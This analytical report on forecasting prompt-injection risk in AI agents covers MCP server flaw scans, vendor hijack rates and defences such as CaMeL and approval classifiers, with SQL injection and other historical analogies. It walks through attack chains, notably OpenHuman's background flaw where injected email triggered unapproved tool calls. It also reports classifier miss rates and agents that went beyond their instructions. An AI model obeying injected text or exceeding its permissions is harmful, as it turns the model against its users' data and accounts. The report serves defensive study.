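| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | Flaws exploited through an agent | 106 |

Zha and colleagues confirmed about 470 times as many flaws per server as Sun and colleagues did. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Sun and colleagues looked for three types of flaw and excluded tools whose purpose is to run commands. Zha and colleagues included many more types, and one of their main examples is a tool that runs any command it receives.

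The published error rates also don't count every missed flaw. Zha and colleagues confirmed 124 of their scanner's 150 reports, a precision of 83%, compared with 19% for the widely used code checker Semgrep on the same servers. Precision doesn't count missed flaws. When the researchers turned off their scanner's filters, they confirmed 44 more, so the full version had missed at least a quarter of the 168 flaws then known. Sun and colleagues report no false positives and a false negative rate of 7.7%, but that rate covers only the three types of flaw they looked for.

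The sample doesn't support multiplying Zha and colleagues' 27,123 unconfirmed reports by 83% to estimate 22,000 flaws. It produced 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the full collection. Servers with at least 50 tools supplied 31% of all reports about chains of tools, but none of those in the sample. Flaws also cluster, with all 19 confirmed chains in nine servers, so the published margin of error (77% to 89%) is probably too narrow.

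Most of what these scans found belongs in the wide count. Padilla excluded attacks that work by misleading the agent's model, and so did Kumar and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' census is the closest thing to a scan for the strict count, but it counts capabilities instead of flaws.

Reports of missing access controls can mislead in a similar way. Padilla found that 92% of the 414 servers lacked OAuth, a standard way to grant limited access, but some of those servers used other credentials. Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credentials in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464 (23%).

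Connectors can also have more privileges than they need. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentBound* that many MCP servers run on the user's computer with all the rights of the program that started them. A maps connector could then read private files, although none of its advertised tools does so. An injected instruction can normally use only the tools a server offers, so the extra rights matter mainly when a tool has a flaw or the server itself is malicious. The researchers generated permission lists for the 296 most popular servers and sent 96 of the lists to the servers' developers. Those who replied judged 80.9% correct as written. Even if all 96 had replied, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points.

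### Test whether more connectors mean proportionally more flaws

If records grew in proportion to connectors, Stein's 36-fold rise in tools should have produced a similar rise in CVE records. TrendAI's count of agentic AI records grew only 3.6-fold in 2025. One way to express the relationship is $R \propto C^{\beta}$, where $C$ is the number of connectors or tools and $\beta = 1$ means proportional growth. The two figures give

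$$\beta \approx \frac{\ln 3.6}{\ln 36} \approx 0.36$$

This is a crude estimate from one pair of numbers. The periods don't match, and TrendAI's category includes agents that have nothing to do with MCP. Records also lag behind new products, because someone has to find the flaws first. But these problems can't explain a gap this large, so strict proportionality doesn't hold over this period. There are several reasons to expect such a gap.

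Shared libraries reduce the number of records per product. Help Net Security reports that CrewAI, DSPy, Microsoft GraphRAG and dozens of other agent frameworks use LiteLLM, a library for connecting software to language models. A flaw in LiteLLM could expose all of them and still get one record. CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in core MCP software that hundreds of thousands of developers used, is also a single record. Copied code has the opposite effect, because each product needs its own fix and should get its own record.

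Abandoned servers inflate the connector count. Padilla found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan were unreachable three days later, and interprets this as rapid turnover. Some of them were probably only offline temporarily. The next scan confirmed only 25 servers that the first had not, so if all 193 had shut down for good, the population would have shrunk by 36% in three days. Many servers may also never have had many users. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new servers in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025, so publishing one now takes little effort.

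An obscure server can still produce a record if someone searches it for flaws. Sun and colleagues' scan had led to 67 CVE numbers by the time they published, equal to 70% of the MCP server flaws that TrendAI counted for 2025. A few more scans like it could push $\beta$ above 1 for a year without any change in the software.

Use and scrutiny are both concentrated in a few products. Servers from registered companies supply 5% of the tools in Stein's dataset but 58% of downloads. In OWASP's survey, n8n accounts for nearly half of the advisories for the five most affected projects. As a hypothetical example, suppose five popular products each receive 20 vulnerability records a year and 95 obscure ones each receive 0.1, for a total of 109.5. Adding another 95 obscure products would nearly double the number of products but raise the total by only 9%, while adding five more popular ones would raise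 it by 91%.

A forecaster should therefore count products above a minimum level of use and keep the total number of listed connectors as a secondary measure. For the ten-year forecast, a $\beta$ of about 0.3 to 1 is reasonable until the 2026 records are classified. Values near 1 make more sense if automated scanning also reaches the obscure servers.

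## Estimate how autonomy and defences change the chance of a hijack

An agent's connectors determine which routes an attacker can try. Whether an attempt works depends on how much the agent reads, what it may do without asking, and how well its defences work. To estimate the risk, a forecaster needs to know how often the agent encounters malicious content and the hijack rate, the chance that one such exposure makes the agent do what the attacker wants.

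### Break autonomy into measurable parts

A single autonomy score would combine things that affect the risk in different ways. It is more useful to record five parts separately:

| Part of autonomy | What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | Tool calls between two messages from the user | Each step can bring in new text or act on text the agent has already read |
| Outside items read | Emails, pages and files per day that an outsider could have written | Limits the number of exposures |
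| Actions without approval | Share of tool calls that no person reviews | Affects whether a misled model can do harm |
| Background runs | Runs per day with no user present | Adds exposures when nobody is watching |
| Persistent memory | How long text from one task remains available to later ones | Lets one planted text act many times |

Averages can hide changes in these measures. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that Claude Code's longest runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. Run time is also a poor substitute for the number of steps, because a faster model takes more steps in the same time.

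Outside forecasters rarely have a vendor's usage logs. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, proposes scoring an agent's orchestration code (the program that runs the agent) without running it. A forecaster could score the same open-source agents every year. The code would show whether an agent asks for approval by default, but not how many users turn those requests off.

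Persistent memory is the hardest part to observe. VulnCheck's *OpenHarness* (2026) describes a flaw that let people writing to an agent through a remote channel put their own text into its project context files. An agent may consult such files in many later tasks, so one successful write can cause repeated exposures long after the attacker has gone.

### Follow a background flaw in OpenHuman

CVE-2026-54142 shows what can happen when an agent works with no user present. OpenHuman is an assistant that connects to services such as Gmail, Slack and Notion. According to vuln.today, the flaw worked as follows in versions before 0.57.13:

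1. An outsider sent content to an account that the user had connected.
2. A background process picked it up on its next run, by default within 20 minutes.
3. If the model followed instructions in the content, it called a tool, for example to forward an email.
4. OpenHuman's approval gate treated every tool call made outside an interactive chat as already approved, so the user never saw a prompt.

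The default interval allows 72 runs a day, but the number of exposures depends on what outsiders send. One malicious email counts as one exposure unless the agent reads it again. Because the agent runs in the background, an exposure can happen without the user asking for anything. The attack still depended on the model obeying the injected text, which vuln.today lists as a practical limit on exploitation.

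### Measure what approval prompts catch

Even a working approval gate helps only if people sometimes refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they look at plans more critically than at permission prompts.

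Many people also turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports Anthropic's finding that new users approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Some of that difference may exist because more trusting users keep using the product, rather than because individuals become more trusting.

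Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Developers working on their own projects might be more careful than testers with nothing at stake, but a real attacker would try to make the command look harmless. Anthropic also published the study to support its decision to make auto mode the default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

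The default changed on 14 August 2026 for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow in late October. A series that tracks only the share of actions a person reviews will show a sudden rise in autonomy at these dates. If the classifier works as well as Anthropic's tests suggest, the chance of harm may have fallen at the same time. The forecaster should therefore also record what replaced the human reviewer.

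### Calculate the chance over many exposures

Let $p$ be the hijack rate and $k$ the number of exposures. If the exposures are independent, the agent resists all of them with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one hijack is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p$ = 0.5% and $k$ = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Halving the hijack rate lowers the result to 39%, and doubling the number of exposures raises it to 87%.

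An exposure is an item that contains an attack, which is much rarer than an item from an outsider. Suppose an agent reads 50,000 outside items a year and one in 10,000 is malicious. The agent then has five exposures a year, and its annual chance of being hijacked is about 2.5%. That chance would reach 63% only if one item in 250 were malicious.

The same formula can account for approval. If a share $a$ of harmful actions gets past the reviewer, the chance of harm per exposure is $p \times a$. Anthropic's testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands, which would lower the chance of harm over 200 exposures from 63% to 58%. The classifier let through 11%, which would lower the chance to about 10%. These are rough illustrations, because the commands in the study did not come from prompt injections. The calculation also assumes that an attack able to mislead the model is no better than average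 at getting past the reviewer.

### Allow for exposures that are not independent

The formula usually overstates the risk from repeated attempts on one target. We can check this against Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, which gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The fourth column below shows the number of such scenarios the formula predicts.

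| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts per scenario | Hijacked scenarios if independent | Hijacked scenarios observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, with safeguards | 0.39% | 200 | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, with safeguards | 2.05% | 200 | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.18% | 200 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browsing, without safeguards | 2.64% | 10 | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

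Successes cluster because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. All five successful attempts against Opus 5 in the third row, for example, came from the same scenario. If $p$ varies between scenarios and has an average of $\bar p$, then

$$1 - E\left[(1-p)^k\right] \le 1 - (1-\bar p)^k$$

Suppose nine scenarios in ten are immune and the tenth has a hijack rate of 5% per attempt. The average rate is still 0.5%, but after 200 attempts the attacker succeeds in about 10% of scenarios, not the 63% that the formula gives. Where a vendor publishes the share of scenarios that attackers broke, that share is a better guide to a long campaign than the formula.

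The formula can also underestimate the chance of a hijack, since an attacker who learns from each failure will have a higher $p$ on later attempts. More attempts also make detection more likely, so the effect depends on what the attacker can see and how closely someone monitors the agent.

Exposures are also linked across users. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people whose agents all run the same model. At a hijack rate of 0.5%, the expected number of hijacks is five, but the email might work on hundreds of agents or on none. This link leaves the expected number of hijacks unchanged but makes the yearly total much less predictable.

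### Read each hijack rate with its test conditions

Hijack rates from late 2026 range from below 0.1% to above 50%. The Claude Fable 5.1 results in this table come from its system card, and the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol come from a July test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs.

| Model | Setting | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Rate without injection safeguards | Rate with safeguards |
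|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, tools and computer use | Fixed set that had worked on several models | 1 | 0.1% | – |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding | Stronger version of that attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5.1 | Operating a computer | Automated attacker trained on the same scenarios | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
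| Fable 5.1 | Browsing | Fixed set developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Tools and browsing | Fixed set developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The automated attacker, a tool from the security firm Gray Swan, searches for attacks and improves them over many trials. Anthropic calls this kind of evaluation adaptive, but in the first coding test Gray Swan trained the attacker against earlier Claude models and then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. An attacker trained against the newer models might do better. However, the automated attacker also has an advantage, because it practises on the exact scenarios in the test and gets 200 attempts at each.

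The coding results for Fable 5.1 mostly measure the older Claude Opus 4.8, which answers requests that a safety classifier blocks for cybersecurity reasons. The classifier diverted 95% of requests in the first coding test and about 64% in the second. In the second test, none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a hijack. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous attacks. For someone using the product, the relevant hijack rate is the one for both models combined.

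None of the 1,100 browsing attempts succeeded against Anthropic's full safeguards, but the true success rate may not be zero. If the attempts were independent, it could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. Because successes cluster within scenarios, counting the 110 scenarios is safer, and by that count up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable.

Trajectory Labs likewise recorded no successes in 720 attempts against each of three Claude models running auto mode. It gave Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol the same browser tools. This made the comparison fairer but left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI also updated its approval system before Anthropic published the results.

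Other vendors' models did worse on the fixed Gray Swan benchmark. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1, 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash (the strongest model from another company), and between 24% and 53% for most of the rest. Under the formula, that last range corresponds to average rates of roughly 1.8% to 4.9% per attempt, though the true averages are probably higher because of clustering. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but Anthropic chose which results to publish. Anthropic left out models that recent attack competitions had targeted, because attacks tailored to them would have made the comparison unfair.

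An industry-wide hijack rate should give more weight to models that read more outside content. Budget models may deserve a large weight because companies use them for repetitive, high-volume work. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports better resistance to hidden commands in Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for such work. Until vendors publish usage by model, separate rates for well-defended and poorly defended agents are better than a combined rate.

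### Compare models on the same test

Published hijack rates often change because the test changed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July that attackers had a 2.0% success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's figure for the same model in September was 4.8%. By then the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test allowed older models to answer blocked requests.

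Claude Fable 5's coding results changed even more. Digital Applied (2026) gives a rate of 0.41% from the June system card. The September card gives 9.70% with one attacker and 86.87% with a stronger one. Comparing only the first and last figures would make the model seem to have become more than 200 times easier to hijack in three months.

Older models answered blocked requests, but that cannot explain the whole rise. Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests in the 9.70% test, yet its own rate in June was only 2.09%, so the attacker, scenarios or settings had probably changed as well.

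Comparisons of models on the same test show that robustness improved during 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results, compares Claude Opus 4.6, from February, with Claude Mythos Preview, from April. The September system card compares Fable 5 with Fable 5.1.

| Test without injection safeguards | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing, early 2026 | Opus 4.6: 80.41% | Mythos Preview: 0.68% |
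| Operating a computer, one attempt, early 2026 | Opus 4.6: 17.8% | Mythos Preview: 0.43% |
| Browsing, September | Fable 5: 6.04% | Fable 5.1: 2.64% |
| Operating a computer, September | Fable 5: 2.50% | Fable 5.1: 0.07% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | Fable 5: 6.5% | Fable 5.1: 1.0% |

The table leaves out the September coding tests because Opus 4.8 answered so many of the requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports that the model roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test.

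These comparisons don't justify extending the decline for ten years. They cover one vendor over less than a year. Mythos Preview was also a much more capable model than Opus 4.6, so part of the first improvement comes from the difference in model class. Newer or larger models aren't always harder to hijack. In the September browsing test, Claude Sonnet 5 had a rate of 0.28%, lower than Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. Attackers are improving too, as the stronger coding attacker shows.

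To track hijack rates over many years, a forecaster should keep a fixed set of attacks to measure progress against old methods, and use a new attacker each year to estimate current risk. The forecaster should also run each new attacker against the previous year's models, to separate the effect of changes in the models from the effect of changes in the attacks.

### Make the model harder to mislead

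There are two main ways to defend an agent. The first makes hijacks less likely by using training or separate detectors to help the model recognise and ignore injected text. Anthropic's products use detectors called probes, which scan web pages, files and other tool results before the model sees them. If the text looks like an attack, the probe adds a warning to treat the text with suspicion and focus on the user's request.

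Probes helped much more in some tests than in others. In the stronger coding test, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%. For Sonnet 5 with its reasoning mode on, the rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Multiplying a single hijack rate by a standard discount for probes would therefore give misleading results.

Defences can look much stronger than they are when they are tested against attackers who don't adapt. *The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. These attacks bypassed most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A forecaster should give little weight to a defence's result against a fixed list of old attacks.

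### Keep untrusted text away from risky actions

The second approach limits what an agent can do if its model is misled. Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent can't combine all three risky properties, which are reading outside content, using private data and acting independently, unless a person approves. The drawback is that users often want all three. Human approval is also a weak safeguard if reviewers approve almost everything.

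CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, goes further. It comes closer than detectors do to the separation that parameterised queries give databases. In outline, it works like this:

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program for carrying it out.
2. A second model, which has no access to tools, extracts information from emails, web pages and other untrusted content.
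3. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each piece of information came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks whether a security policy allows that information to go to that tool.

An injected instruction therefore can't add a new step to the program. It can still corrupt information, for instance by making the second model extract a false date or write a biased summary.

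*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is probably larger for flexible assistants, because a model can't write a fixed program for a request such as "do whatever this email asks" before reading the email. Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users may approve exceptions out of habit.

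Anthropic's auto mode combines both approaches. Besides the probes, a classifier checks many of the agent's actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the web pages or files the agent has read, so injected text can't reach it directly. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check uses reasoning to evaluate the flagged actions.

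In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. If false alarms were independent, an agent taking 200 harmless actions would still have about a 55% chance of having at least one blocked. The two checks together missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. The real cases are the better test of overeager agents, but there are only 52 of them and none tests for deliberate hijacking. In later work with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, Anthropic reduced the miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

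Better training lowers $p$, action checks lower $a$, and a design like CaMeL closes some routes completely but leaves others open. Forecasters should model the effect of such a design as fewer exposed routes, because a lower average hijack rate would wrongly imply that enough attempts could succeed through the closed ones.

### Separate the effect on attacks from the effect on CVE counts

A lower hijack rate should reduce successful attacks much more than it reduces CVE records. Suppose a model update cuts the rate for one flawed agent from 5% to 0.5%. An attacker who gets one attempt succeeds a tenth as often. A researcher who can make 1,000 independent attempts still has a 99% chance of demonstrating the flaw and may get a CVE number. If the rate falls to 0.05%, the researcher's chance drops to 39%. The researcher's chances would be lower if successes were clustered, but CVE records would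 still fall later and more slowly than successful attacks.

Many records also describe a fault in the surrounding software that remains whichever model the agent uses. OpenHuman's approval gate would have been faulty even with a model highly resistant to injection. OSV's *CVE-2026-55743* describes another OpenHuman flaw, in which an agent could misuse a permitted command to run others. The attack starts with injected text, so the record belongs in the strict count, but its labels are for command injection and an incomplete blocklist. Better model training would make the attack less likely but would not fix the blocklist.

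Some flaws do depend on the model, as with Kiro Web. But if an agent lets users choose a model, a researcher can demonstrate the attack on the weakest supported one, so the best model's hijack rate is a poor predictor of how many records the agent will receive.

As with vendor advisories, greater autonomy can reduce the number of CVE records while making attacks more harmful. Two of the Strands Agents records exist because a crafted prompt could turn off a consent request, a flaw that an agent can't have if it never asks for consent.

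Design-level defences may raise the count before they lower it, because a vendor that starts enforcing strict rules on data and tools creates new boundaries, and researchers can report each way around them as a vulnerability. For the strict count, a forecaster can reasonably assume that better models will reduce new records only slightly over the next year or two, and allow for a larger but uncertain reduction later if designs like CaMeL become common.

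## Draw base rates from earlier kinds of software flaw

Better-designed agents may eventually reduce the number of prompt-injection records, but that hasn't happened yet, so the only evidence on how long a decline takes comes from older kinds of flaw. Four have useful histories: SQL injection, cross-site scripting (XSS), memory-safety errors (which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't) and malicious Office macros (small programs embedded in documents). In all four, as in prompt injection, an outsider's content can end up controlling what the software does.

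### Put the yearly counts side by side

MITRE's *Vulnerability Type Distributions in CVE* sorts the CVE records from 2001 to 2006 into 37 types. For later years, stack.watch's *2019 Security Vulnerability Report* and *2024 Security Vulnerability Report* give counts by weakness, and TridentStack's *CVE Lookup* gives the total for 2024.

| Year | All CVE records | SQL injection | XSS | Memory errors |
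|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,432 | 6 (0.4%) | 31 (2.2%) | 279 (19.5%) |
| 2002 | 2,138 | 38 (1.8%) | 187 (8.7%) | 436 (20.4%) |
| 2003 | 1,190 | 36 (3.0%) | 89 (7.5%) | 268 (22.5%) |
| 2004 | 2,546 | 142 (5.6%) | 278 (10.9%) | 392 (15.4%) |
| 2005 | 4,559 | 588 (12.9%) | 728 (16.0%) | 445 (9.8%) |
| 2006 | 6,944 | 944 (13.6%) | 1,282 (18.5%) | 541 (7.8%) |
| 2019 | 16,225 | 446 (2.7%) | 1,877 (11.6%) | 2,965 (18.3%) |
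| 2024 | 39,363 | 2,116 (5.4%) | 6,263 (15.9%) | – |

The early memory figures cover one type, buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for some data. The 2019 figure adds the counts for four labels that now cover this area, and a record with two of the labels would count twice. The 2024 shares may be slightly low, because TridentStack's total for 2019 is 9% higher than stack.watch's.

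The table has no column for macros because a malicious macro usually uses an intended feature of Office rather than a flaw, so there is nothing to assign a CVE number to.

Comparing only 2006 with 2019 misses the peak in SQL injection records in the US database, which the security company SonicWall places in 2008. *Tracking Software Security Topics* (2024) describes a sharp drop in SQL injection after 2009. Over the same years, the number of XSS records held steady while their share fell, and buffer overflows declined slowly before rising again in 2015 and 2016.

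### Separate counts from shares

Between 2003 and 2006, buffer overflows went from 22.5% of CVE records to 7.8%, which sounds like a success for software security. Their yearly count doubled in the same period. The share fell to about a third of its old level because records of all kinds grew faster:

$$\frac{541/268}{6{,}944/1{,}190} \approx \frac{2.02}{5.84} \approx 0.35$$

Most of the new records concerned web applications. MITRE also counted operating-system vendors' advisories separately. Because few of those advisories concerned web flaws, the share involving buffer overflows fell only from 24.7% to 16.1%.

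If a class grows at a yearly rate $g$ and all records grow at a faster rate $G$, the share of the class halves in

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+G) - \ln(1+g)}$$

years. With $g$ = 20% and $G$ = 40%, that takes 4.5 years, by which time the yearly count has more than doubled. A halved share is therefore compatible with a worsening problem. The distinction matters for 2026 in particular. Epoch AI counted about 2.5 times as many records of all kinds from January to November as in the same months of 2025, so a class whose records doubled over that period still lost a fifth of its share.

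### Understand what parameterised queries fixed

SQL injection first appeared in print in December 1998, in the hacker magazine *Phrack*. The flaw comes from building a database command by joining pieces of text. Suppose a shop's website looks up customers by surname and a visitor types O'Brien. The program produces this command:

`SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'`

The database treats the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name and "Brien" as part of the command. This only causes an error message, but someone who carefully chooses the text after the apostrophe can change what the command does.

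A parameterised query avoids the problem as follows:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go: `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE surname = ?`
2. The database works out the structure of the command and fixes it.
3. The program sends the name separately.
4. The database compares the name with the surnames it holds. No character in the name can alter the structure, because the database has finished reading the command.

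The method doesn't require a list of dangerous characters or a guess about what attackers will try. It also predates the attack. Java's standard database interface included it in 1997, but PHP, the language behind many small websites, had no built-in support for using it with the popular MySQL database until PHP 5 in 2004. 2004 is therefore a fair date for when the fix became available to most web developers.

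Records still rose for another four years, and attacks took longer to build up. eWeek (2009) reported that IBM's researchers saw 5,000 SQL injection events a day in May 2008 and 600,000 a day in the summer of 2009, after criminals had automated the attack. In SonicWall's data, attack attempts peaked in 2010, 12 years after the *Phrack* article.

The decline was uneven, and its shape depends on the database. The company DB Networks announced that SQL injection records rose 104% from 2013 to 2014, reaching their highest level since 2011. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, checked this against a database that draws on a couple of thousand more sources than CVE. That database had no more records for 2014 than for 2011, and far more for 2010 than for either year. A forecaster looking only at the CVE figures in early 2015 could easily have mistaken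 one year's doubling for the end of the decline.

### Explain why SQL injection still ranks second

By 2019 the yearly count of SQL injection records had fallen to less than half its 2006 level. It then grew 4.7-fold to 2,116 in 2024, while records of all kinds grew 2.4-fold. The 2024 count is probably the highest up to that year, since the 2008 peak could only have exceeded it if the count had more than doubled between 2006 and 2008. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked SQL injection second, up from third, behind XSS.

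The ranking combines how often a weakness causes a CVE record with how severe those records are on average. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) bases it on 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025. A flaw in an obscure website plug-in adds as much to the frequency score as a flaw in software that millions use. SQL injection also scores high on severity because it often exposes a whole database. *CVE Breadcrumbs* (2025) summarises an analysis of 2011 to 2020 in which SQL injection consistently ranked as the most dangerous weakness, although those years include the low point of its decline.

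Parameterised queries also protect only the developers who use them. A beginner can still build a query by joining text, and the program will pass every ordinary test. Some parts of a command, such as the name of a table or the column to sort by, can't be placeholders, so even careful programmers sometimes have to insert them another way. New programmers also keep writing new software. In 2006 MITRE blamed much of the rise in web flaws on free applications by inexperienced programmers, some of which had hardly any users. Only 21 of that year's 944 SQL injection records appeared in operating-system vendors' advisories. More organisations now issue CVE numbers for this kind of software, which has probably contributed to the recent rise in records.

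SQL injection could be "now rarely seen in websites", as David C writes, and still have a record CVE count, because CVE covers software that people distribute and leaves out code that a company writes for its own site. Better frameworks could have made the flaw rare on the sites people visit while thousands of little-used plug-ins still had it. Similarly, if the main AI assistants became hard to hijack but hobbyists kept publishing weak ones, the average user would be safer even as the count continued to rise.

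### Follow XSS, which never had a single fix

In February 2000 the CERT Coordination Center, a US incident-response organisation, published an advisory on what became known as cross-site scripting. A website that displays visitors' text, such as comments, can send one visitor's script to other visitors' browsers. The remedy is escaping, which converts characters that have a special meaning into harmless equivalents.

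Developers can't convert all text by one rule, because text that is safe in a paragraph may be dangerous inside a link or a script. MITRE noted that every input to a program is a potential route for XSS, and that browsers sometimes repaired malformed pages in ways that let an attack get past a filter. Escaping text by default spread among frameworks only around 2008 to 2010, when the popular frameworks Django and Ruby on Rails adopted it.

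Unlike SQL injection records, XSS records increased. There were 46% more in 2019 than in 2006, and 4.9 times as many in 2024 as in 2006. Their share was 18.5% in 2006, 11.6% in 2019 and 15.9% in 2024. It may have fallen below half its 2006 level in the years between, but if it did, it rose again.

### Check whether a decline is only a change of labels

Memory errors are the oldest of the four classes. James Anderson described them in a 1972 study for the US Air Force, and the Morris worm used one to spread across the early internet in 1988. Languages that prevent most of them have existed for decades, but they were usually too slow or too demanding for operating systems. Rust, which had its first stable release in 2015, was the first widely adopted language to prevent most memory errors while matching the speed of C and C++.

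The share of flaws labelled "buffer overflow" fell from 19.5% in 2001 to 3.3% in 2019, but much of the fall came from dividing the class into narrower labels. Adding back writes and reads outside the permitted area and the use of memory after its release brings the 2019 share to 18.3%, almost the same as in 2001. Someone who followed only the original label would therefore wrongly conclude that the problem was nearly solved well before Rust had much effect. Open Source Security (2020) likewise found that most weakness types kept about the same share from year to year, but judged the US database's labels too unreliable to support firm conclusions.

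The same could happen to CWE-1427. If MITRE adds separate labels for indirect injection or poisoned memory, new records will spread across them and the original label may appear to decline. The strict count avoids this because people read each record.

MITRE's early figures also include an apparent decline that didn't last. In 2006 it reported a noticeable drop in shell metacharacter flaws, which let an attacker pass commands to the operating system, and couldn't say whether software had improved or researchers had lost interest. There were 29 such records that year and 334 in 2019, under the name shell injection. The same kind of command injection is the most common finding in scans of MCP servers today.

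### Learn from Android's decline

The clearest lasting decline in memory errors comes from a single product, Android. Around 2019, Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new Android code, without trying to rewrite the old code. The counts for 2019 and 2024 come from The Hacker News (2025), the counts for 2022 from Google (2022), and the share for 2025 from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025).

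| Year | Memory-safety flaws in Android | Share of Android flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 35% |
| 2024 | Fewer than 50 | 24% |
| 2025 | – | Below 20% |

The 2025 share dates from November, so it was not quite final. Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) explains why changing only the new code was enough. Old code tends to contain far fewer undiscovered flaws than new code because people have had years to find and fix them. Once developers stop adding new flaws, the number remaining falls even if nobody rewrites the old code. From 2019 to 2022, the yearly count fell at a rate that would halve it about every 2.2 years.

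Rust alone can't explain the early part of the decline. It accounted for about 21% of new low-level code in Android 13, the 2022 release, but the count had already dropped by 62%. Google was also writing more new code in Java and Kotlin, which prevent most memory errors. By December 2022, Google had found no memory-safety flaws in about 1.5 million lines of Rust code, and Vander Stoep later put the density of such flaws in Rust at a thousandth of the density in Google's C and C++ code.

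The falling share of memory errors overstates Android's overall improvement. In 2019, 223 memory errors made up 76% of flaws, which implies a total of about 293, including about 70 of other kinds. The 2022 figures imply a total of about 243, including about 158 of other kinds. The annual count of memory errors therefore fell by about 138 between 2019 and 2022, while the count of other flaws rose by about 88, either because more features brought more ordinary mistakes or because researchers turned to other kinds of flaw.

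Android is also an unusually favourable case, because one company decides what language its programmers use and can keep to that decision for years. A comparable change for agents would need the makers of the main agent frameworks to adopt a safer design for everything new. The software around the model could then mature as Android's old code did, but the model itself might not, because vendors replace it every few months and each new one may be vulnerable to attacks that its predecessor resisted.

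### Compare the long delay over Office macros

Concept, the first macro virus to spread widely, infected Word documents in 1995. Microsoft at first warned people before a macro ran, and later versions of Office disabled most macros until the user clicked a button. Macro malware became much less common in the 2000s. It returned around 2014, when criminals found that a convincing message could persuade enough people to click.

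In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a setting that blocked macros in files from the internet, but left it off by default. In February 2022 it announced that Office would block these macros by default. It paused the change in early July after customers complained, then resumed it later that month. The default block came 27 years after the Concept macro virus and six years after the optional setting.

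The email-security company Proofpoint found that the use of macro-enabled attachments in the attack campaigns it analysed fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Most of that period came before the new default had reached many users, so attackers were probably acting in anticipation. Microsoft had also restricted an older type of Excel macro. Many attackers switched to other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts, so the fall in macro attachments doesn't mean an equal fall in successful attacks.

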